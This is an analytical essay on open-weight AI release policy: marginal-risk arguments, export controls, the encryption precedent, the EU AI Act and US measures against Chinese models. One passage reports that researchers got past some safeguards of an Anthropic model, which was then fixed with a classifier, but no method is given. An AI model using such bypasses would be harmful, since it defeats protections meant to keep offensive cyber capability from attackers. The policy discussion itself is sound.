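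Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks of a Chinese model that people have already downloaded are unavoidable in this sense, because people will keep using it whatever Anthropic does. A model that Moonshot might publish next spring is only a forecast. If forecasts counted as unavoidable risks, companies could justify their own releases by citing each other's plans.

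Anthropic has to meet extra requirements when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument. It must publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from going ahead;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in a risk report, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as more honest than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It adds that the net effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy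 and how other companies react.

Google DeepMind shares the premise that one company's precautions are less effective when others don't take them. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a third-party summary, quotes the company as calling frontier safety "a global public good" and its protection "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole". ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, reports a similar acknowledgement about security measures. Neither statement permits Google to drop a safeguard because a competitor lacks it, but Google could cite both as reasons to do so.

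### The American releases of 2026

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued mainly from competition, saying that American open models should be the best in the world and that the government should remove the hurdles they face. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports that he also asked for looser American limits on training data and protection for distillation, while supporting continued export controls on chips. In the same essay, he gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models.

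Meta could also have made a marginal-risk argument for releasing Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model 35 points on its general index, compared with 36 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 38 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, so it can run on a powerful personal computer, but so can the Qwen model, which is slightly smaller and scores higher. Muse Glimmer therefore gave attackers little general ability that they couldn't already get by downloading other models. A general index is weak evidence of ability in biology or hacking, and Meta would need separate tests to make the same claim about those.

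Zuckerberg's goal also conflicts with the marginal-risk argument. A company can say that its model adds no new risk only while the model is no better than existing open ones. If American open models become the best in the world, their developers will have to justify whatever risk the improvement adds.

Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, has a safety policy, one of twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It also signed the industry letter opposing restrictions. That letter argues for open weights in general, whereas OpenAI's study was about a particular model.

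### How small increments add up

Suppose that developers agree to publish a model only if it exceeds the best existing open model by no more than some fraction r. If the best model starts at a capability of c<sub>0</sub> and each release uses the whole allowance, then after n releases the best open model is at

c<sub>n</sub> = c<sub>0</sub>(1 + r)<sup>n</sup>.

With r at 10%, the eighth release brings open models to 1.1<sup>8</sup> = 2.14 times the original level of capability, even if every developer keeps to the rule. Lowering r to 5% only delays the doubling until the fifteenth release. At the end of the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues similarly advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump.

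Real benchmark scores don't grow so neatly, and harm can grow more slowly than the score or much faster. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, like the simulated corporate attack in the British cyber tests, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 97% roughly doubles the success rate, to 38%. Some of the margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several points wide, so the team could have missed a two-point difference.

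The baseline has risen considerably since that study. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's tests could complete a simulated network attack without hints. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the British simulation in one of ten attempts. The two simulations differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer that uses the best open model as its standard could, under an unchanged policy, justify releasing a much more capable model in late 2026 than a year earlier.

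So far, Chinese developers have probably done more than American ones to raise the standard. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of the Chinese models in biology, and Muse Glimmer was slightly behind them on general ability.

### Whether refusing would achieve anything

Supporters of the comparison can reply that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally dangerous one is already available. Attackers will use the existing model, while researchers and businesses lose whatever was useful about the new one. This argument is hard to dispute when the models are equally dangerous. It is weaker when the new model is 10% better, because attackers then gain something, and developers often can't measure whether the gain matters. It is weaker still if the rival's model has not come out yet, since a delay of a few months can give defenders time to prepare.

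The reply also covers only one decision at a time. If other companies will cite a release to justify their own, its effects include the later models it helps justify. The size of that effect depends on whether rivals' releases actually influence those companies' decisions. Chinese developers have their own commercial reasons to publish, so an American company's refusal might not slow them at all. Still, the Zhipu engineer who pointed out that the United States already has better models was making much the same argument from the Chinese side. One engineer's remark is little evidence that both sides rely on this argument, but if they do, each side's releases make the other's easier to defend.

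### Fixed baselines

The simplest remedy is to measure every release against the same starting point. Under a fixed baseline, the eighth model in the example counts as 114% above the starting level instead of 10% above the previous model. Company policies already contain versions of this. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice in biology compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Later releases, whether from China or from the companies themselves, don't change these baselines.

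A fixed baseline becomes more artificial every year, because testers have to estimate how people would perform without tools that everyone now uses. It also doesn't stop developers from arguing that restriction is futile once a Chinese developer publishes a model above the threshold. OpenAI wrote its clause about other developers for this situation, but it could hardly meet the clause's condition of staying more protective if it released open weights.

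*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison with existing models and proposes the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier. It also proposes "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that would require a new assessment. New tests after release would help, because users can fine-tune a model or find better ways to use it long after the developer compared it with its rivals. But the closed frontier keeps advancing, so open models could stay a few months behind it and become very dangerous without ever triggering the strictest tests.

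A developer could use the fixed baseline to measure how dangerous open models have become, and the current baseline to estimate how much harm it would prevent by withholding one more. OpenAI could then add each small increase in risk to a running total and require the board's approval for a release once the total passes a limit. That would not stop Moonshot from publishing, but OpenAI could no longer present each increase in isolation.

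## How US and allied rules on release treat foreign open models

When governments decide what to control, they consider what foreign suppliers offer, as developers do. If a foreign supplier has an equally good product, a licence requirement may mostly reduce the home country's sales. American officials argued about this long before language models, most fiercely over encryption in the 1990s.

The US has tried two very different controls on AI models. A rule from January 2025 would have loosened automatically as open models grew, but the next administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two closed models with a letter to a single company, then lifted the restriction 18 days later.

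### Foreign availability in export law

Export controls, as Cremean (2026) describes them, are federal regulations on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main statute for items with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. Under those rules, an item has foreign availability if it meets four conditions:

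- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- Its quality is comparable to that of the controlled American item.
- The country that the control targets can actually get it.
- Enough of it is on offer to make the control ineffective.

A Chinese open model easily meets three of these, since anyone can download it and copies are unlimited. Whether its quality is comparable is disputed and depends on the task. GLM-5.2 came close to Mythos Preview on written science questions but was far behind it at building exploits.

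Even when all four conditions are met, the government can keep the control on national-security grounds. The 2018 statute only describes unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective, and directs officials to consider what other countries are developing before they list an emerging technology.

US export regulations don't cover published technology and software, so they place few limits on further copies of a model's weights once they are online. Most of the debate has therefore been about closed models.

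### The encryption precedent

Until late 1996, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. The government wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with short keys, typically 40 bits, so Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, so an eavesdropper needs at most that many attempts to find it. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many possible values.

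In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. Under his executive order, the usual provisions on foreign availability did not apply to encryption, because he had determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, found 805 hardware and software products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used strong algorithms such as Triple DES. Hoffman's team judged the foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. They also noticed that some foreign companies used the US export controls in their advertising, suggesting that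 American products meant red tape and weak encryption. The survey measured supply, not how many of the people whose communications American agencies wanted to read had switched to a foreign product.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a one-time technical review. Exports to the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Programmers could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

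Foreign products were one of several reasons for the change. Online commerce needed strong encryption, American software companies had lobbied for years, and a bill to relax the controls had wide support in the House. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel also found that the controls on source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing. The episode shows that foreign availability can help to end a control, but not that it is enough on its own.

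### Where the analogy fails

A buyer who chose German encryption over American in 1999 lost nothing, because Triple DES protected a message equally well whoever sold it, and still did a few years later. AI models vary in capability and are out of date within months. An attacker who settled for Kimi K3 in July 2026 got a model much worse at building exploits than the leading American ones, so it was a partial substitute at best.

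The supply of open models also differs from that of encryption software. Any competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, which is why 35 countries had some in 1999 and nobody could have cut off their supply of new ciphers. Training a near-frontier model takes a large computing cluster, and only a handful of companies publish such models. Most of these companies are subject to the Chinese government, and some train on American chips. The supply of models could therefore shrink, for example if Beijing tightened the export catalogue it is now revising.

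Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, so the old controls on it left ordinary people abroad less secure. A model that finds software flaws can protect people too, but it also helps attackers directly. The case for letting everyone have strong encryption therefore applies only partly to such a model, and hardly at all to one that helps design pathogens.

The analogy works better for costs. In 2026, as in 1999, foreign suppliers advertised that their products were free of American controls, and American companies had to worry that customers might not come back.

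### Early proposals for AI models

In May 2024, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for exporting AI systems. It targeted systems that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it never became law. Supporters of open models worried that officials could use the new powers against published weights.

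NTIA's July 2024 report on open models concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at the time, but couldn't rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government build the capacity to collect evidence, judge it against set thresholds and act if a model crossed them. This approach considers marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already use, so the availability of foreign open models counts against restriction.

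Export controls on open models also face a practical objection. An exporter has to know who receives the item, and a company that checks the identity of everyone who downloads its weights no longer has an open release. A Just Security essay on software exports points out that such controls would also do little about misuse by people inside the United States. A restriction aimed at criminals in general would need a domestic rule on release, and export law is poorly suited to creating one.

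### The January 2025 control on weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced the first American control on model weights. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule covered chips. BIS justified the control on models by citing the danger that AI would help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance.

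BIS created a new entry on its list of controlled items, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that, under the main exception, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export their weights without a licence to anywhere except countries under an arms embargo, if they met security conditions. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with chips that depended on American technology.

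Three kinds of model stayed outside the control:

- models with published weights, whatever their size;
- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one;
- closed models built on published weights with only limited further training.

BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this restricted only a narrow class of models and left most open-source development uncontrolled.

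The exemption for weaker closed models follows the logic of foreign availability. Requiring an export license for a closed model achieves little if a stronger one is free to download. BIS made the adjustment automatic, so no company had to apply for an assessment, and an American open release would have had the same effect as a foreign one.

### How one foreign release would have freed American models

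WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. Let C be that number for a closed model and C<sub>open</sub> the number for the largest published model. The closed model falls under the control if

C ≥ max(10<sup>26</sup>, C<sub>open</sub>).

Suppose that American companies have three closed models above the threshold and no published model is above it. A Chinese company then publishes a model that took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. All the numbers are invented.

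| American closed model | Training operations | Before the Chinese release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled | Free |
| B | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled | Free |
| C | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Controlled | Controlled |

The American companies could now send the weights of A and B to any country without a licence under this entry, even though no American official had decided to allow it. Because nobody can recall published weights, the effective threshold could only rise.

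Each large release would also have widened the exemption for models derived from it. A company could keep its own version of an open model closed without a licence if the further training took no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. With the new Chinese model as the base, that limit would be 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> if the 10% applies to the total rather than to the base model's operations.

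The rule's weak point is that it compares models by the number of operations used to train them. The largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026 reached only about a fifth of the rule's minimum, so the Chinese models of that autumn would not have freed any American models, even though testers found them only months behind. Conversely, if a foreign developer spent 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a badly designed model and published it, the rule would free much better American models. A rule that compared results on dangerous tasks would follow foreign availability more closely, but exporters would find it harder to apply. They can count their own operations, whereas published estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from three to seven months.

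In January 2025, BIS didn't think any existing model met the control's criteria, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

### Rescission and the AI Action Plan

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also put the rescission on its regulatory agenda. Nobody had to obtain a licence under ECCN 4E091, so there is no evidence about how the automatic exemption would have worked.

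In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats open models mainly as a way to gain influence. It argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States needs leading ones of its own. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer and gives the government a supporting role, such as improving startups' and academics' access to computing power. It also asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. On this view, a strong Chinese open model is a reason to publish more American ones. That responds to the concern about losing users to China, but it doesn't address what happens when an open model is capable enough to be dangerous.

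### The June 2026 directive

Eleven months later, the same administration used export law to cut off almost everyone's access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

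Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to a Bloomberg account of the letter, relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department threatened the company with criminal charges.

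In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

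### The legal basis

With the 2025 rule gone, no entry on the control list covered model weights. The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence use the models served. The second, from the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

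The government would have a harder time showing that Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

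Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy its abilities through distillation. The essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners. If slow and laborious extraction doesn't count as release there, it is hard to see why it should for a model. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

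### From partial return to full lifting

On 18 June, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In one, they asked whether other publicly available models, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. This is the foreign-availability question, except that it also covers American models.

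On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the terms. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

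Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technical fix, a new classifier (a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests). In more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocked the technique that Amazon had found, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

The directive was part of a looser system of informal requests. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed but didn't want the arrangement to become permanent. Under the 2018 statute, export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS quoted that language in 2025 as a reason for giving companies four months to prepare, but Anthropic got no notice.

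### GLM-5.2 and the futility argument

Z.ai started offering GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, but only to subscribers to its coding plan (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The weights followed on 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, date the open release to 13 June, three days early. They call it "the market's reply" and take the whole episode as evidence that denial doesn't work.

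Three days matter little to the broader argument, because a model with 753 billion parameters takes far longer than that to train. Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick sent his letter, so the directive can have affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* finds the Saturday launch unusual and suspects that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of resentment against Anthropic, which had already annoyed researchers with hidden safeguards. That guess about motive is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that the American restriction produced the model.

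GLM-5.2 also could not replace what the directive took away. It trailed Fable 5 in general ability and was well behind even Mythos Preview, a model from April, at building exploits. Downloading GLM-5.2 on 16 June would not have provided Mythos-level hacking skills. The futility argument requires a comparable product, which did not exist for the most dangerous capability.

Anthropic's own tests provide better evidence of futility. Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an older Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and so did Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw in one case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, cutting off Fable 5 did not deny foreigners the reported behaviour,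 which they could already get from other models.

So whether the restriction could have helped depends on what the government feared. If officials wanted to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report, the restriction was futile from the start, even if Z.ai had released nothing. If they feared that somebody would soon find a way to unlock everything the underlying model could do, the restriction could have bought time, because no foreign substitute existed. Lutnick didn't make clear in his letter which of these was the concern, and 18 days is too short to show how much harm a longer delay would prevent.

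### What the shutdown cost

The events of June are more informative about the drawbacks of restriction. GLM-5.2 was good enough for much ordinary programming, and customers who had just lost Fable 5 had a reason to try it. Interconnects argued the shutdown gave Z.ai time to win the cheaper end of the market. The lower price would have attracted some of these customers anyway. Willison found most hosts charging $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's recent Opus models.

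Graylin and Rosenwasser are more worried about trust. They point to the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and to Rio de Janeiro's city government, which on 14 June published a model built on Qwen. These examples suggest that others saw a chance to sell independence from Washington, much as foreign encryption companies did in 1999. They are weaker evidence of a lasting shift, since Rio must have started its model well before the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser also describe the rise of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. They put the Chinese models' share at under 2% in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, but a directive issued in mid-June can explain little of that growth.

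They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the leading labs' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since the regulations don't count lawful permanent residents or naturalised citizens as foreign, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

American controls couldn't stop the Chinese company Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Z.ai was already on a US blacklist and reportedly trained the model entirely on Huawei chips. If that report is right, tighter limits on Nvidia chips wouldn't have delayed the model either.

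### After June

American policy on release still treats closed and open models differently. The White House has a voluntary pre-release review for frontier models, but its guidelines reportedly don't apply to open-weight ones, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). An American company can therefore face more scrutiny for releasing a closed model than an open one, even though it can monitor and switch off only the closed model. This difference makes some sense as a way to avoid handicapping American open models against Chinese ones, but less sense as protection against misuse.

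In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The obvious chokepoints come before publication: chips, computing services and the unpublished weights.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the availability of a similar model elsewhere does not exempt it. Making weights available for download in Europe can count as placing a model on the market, so the Act reaches Moonshot and Z.ai as well as Meta and Mistral.

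EU rules exempt developers of open models from preparing certain technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. Cooley notes that these developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions apply only to models with a free and open licence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with restrictions that depend on the number of users, or that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's probably doesn't, because it requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot.

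The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model on the strength of its capabilities. The developer then has to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

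Open and closed models have the same duties here. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one from 2025, so it reaches the largest Chinese training runs. If training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (C ≈ 6ND), Kimi K3 would cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2 has only about 40 billion active parameters, so it would need about 42 trillion. The presumption could therefore miss GLM-5.2, which British testers found only four months behind on narrow hacking tasks, unless the Commission designated it separately.

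The duty to reduce risks is hard to meet with open weights because the developer has to do most of the work before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing the weights. A company that sells access can add a filter when testers find a problem. *Beyond the Binary*, which came out just before the first duties for general-purpose models took effect, doubted that existing governance frameworks were ready for models whose safeguards users can remove.

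The European Commission would also have difficulty enforcing the rules against a company in Beijing. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A fine is a real threat to Alibaba, which does business in Europe, but much less of one to a startup with no European office. Withdrawal wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

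A developer can also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence, as Tencent did with some earlier Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The rule therefore affects businesses in Europe that want to use the model openly, but has little effect on anyone who downloads it privately.

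## What barring Chinese open models at home can and cannot do

A month after the June directive cut foreigners off from two American models, the Trump administration was discussing how to keep Americans from using Chinese ones. A market restriction like this can change which models banks, startups and government agencies run. It has little effect on criminals or foreign users, although much of the alarm about Chinese models concerns those two groups.

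### From Kimi K3 to the disclosure plan

Four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had already tried to block or discourage Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security officials had considered a public warning about the labs. The White House had considered an order letting American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 gave supporters of a ban another chance.

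When the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The columnist Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought designations were almost certain. But by 24 July, Kratsios was explicitly defending open models, according to Notebookcheck. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, rejected the accusations and cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against them.

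American companies sent Washington two letters. Nearly 200 startups signed one, and CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, quotes the founder Suhail Doshi predicting that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". The other, an industry letter dated 27 July, opposed broad limits on open models without mentioning China. OpenAI and Google were not among its original signatories but signed within a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Their signatures are some evidence against the charge by David Sacks, the former White House adviser, that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competition. But OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had advocated official guidance that would make Chinese open models a regulatory risk for companies.

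No ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had blacklisted nobody over distillation. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing.

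Two House committee chairmen asked for more in their joint report of 20 November. They want to bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. As far as public reports show, the administration had adopted neither these proposals nor the disclosure plan by early December.

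### What each instrument reaches

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Weights already downloaded | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting American technology to the listed company | No effect | Export licences and penalties |
| Sanctions | Americans who do business with the developer | Little effect unless the user needs a contract | Blocked payments and fines |
| Supply-chain rule | American hosts, sellers or business users, depending on the wording | Private copies keep working | Commerce Department orders and fines |
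| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their contractors | Agencies must remove them | Contract clauses |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies | Private copies keep working | Claims after a breach |
| Disclosure | Companies that use the models | No effect | Checks on what companies publish |

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company but not what they may obtain from it. Z.ai is on the list, yet Amazon made the company's GLM-5.3 generally available to cloud customers in October, according to Global Times (2026), which had the news from Z.ai. Axios reported that a designation would effectively cut off American access to a lab's models without a licence, but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. Designating Moonshot would therefore mainly affect its next model, by making American chips harder to get. The Commerce Department was already investigating how Moonshot obtained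 advanced chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. A designation might also lead cautious legal departments to drop Kimi, though the rule would not require it.

Sanctions go further because they forbid business dealings in both directions. A company that only downloads weights may have no dealings with the developer, but K3's licence requires hosts with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that this contract gives the government a transaction to prohibit. A large host that offered K3 without the contract would be breaking the licence. A bank that runs K3 internally doesn't need a contract, so sanctions on Moonshot could remove the model from cloud catalogues but leave it on the bank's servers. Moonshot could drop the requirement from its next licence, but it would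 lose the revenue from those contracts.

The instrument closest to a ban is the Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme, which lets the department block transactions involving companies under a foreign adversary's control. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In 2024, the department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025, it prohibited a whole category of connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The department could similarly forbid American companies to host Moonshot's models, or all Chinese models above some level of risk.

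A downloaded model keeps working after a ban, unlike Kaspersky's antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without constant updates from its maker. American officials concede that they can't realistically remove or block copies people already run themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. The department would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Inspectors would find a model's origin harder to trace than a car part's, because a company that serves a renamed model over the internet doesn't show anyone its weights.

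Procurement bans have the strongest legal basis, since the government can choose what it buys. Congress created a council in 2018 to recommend such bans, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). DHS issues the orders for civilian agencies. DHS's order against DeepSeek also covers other companies' products built on its models. Contractors must investigate whether they have supplied or used any covered products and report what they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The order took effect on 24 July, nearly three months before DHS published it.

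Most of DHS's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists its data storage in China, the personal information it collects when users open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. A contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers has none of these problems, but the order still applies to it. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited was about the app. The order covers no other Chinese developer, though Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

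The effect of the proposed rule on hosts would depend on how strictly "guarantee" is read. No company can guarantee the security of any large model, American or Chinese, so a strict guarantee would work as a ban on hosting. Microsoft's documentation says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". If hosts were liable only for failing to take reasonable care, they would have a reason to test the models first. Neither version would cover a company that runs the model files itself.

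A disclosure requirement would restrict companies least. Under the plan Reuters described, a company like Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would have to say so on its website. Airbnb says it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American providers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that such labels would mean little without public test results to interpret them. The labels could still help if someone later finds a serious defect in a model, because customers would know which companies to ask about it. That benefit depends on Cursor and similar suppliers also disclosing what their models are built on.

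### Emergency powers and published information

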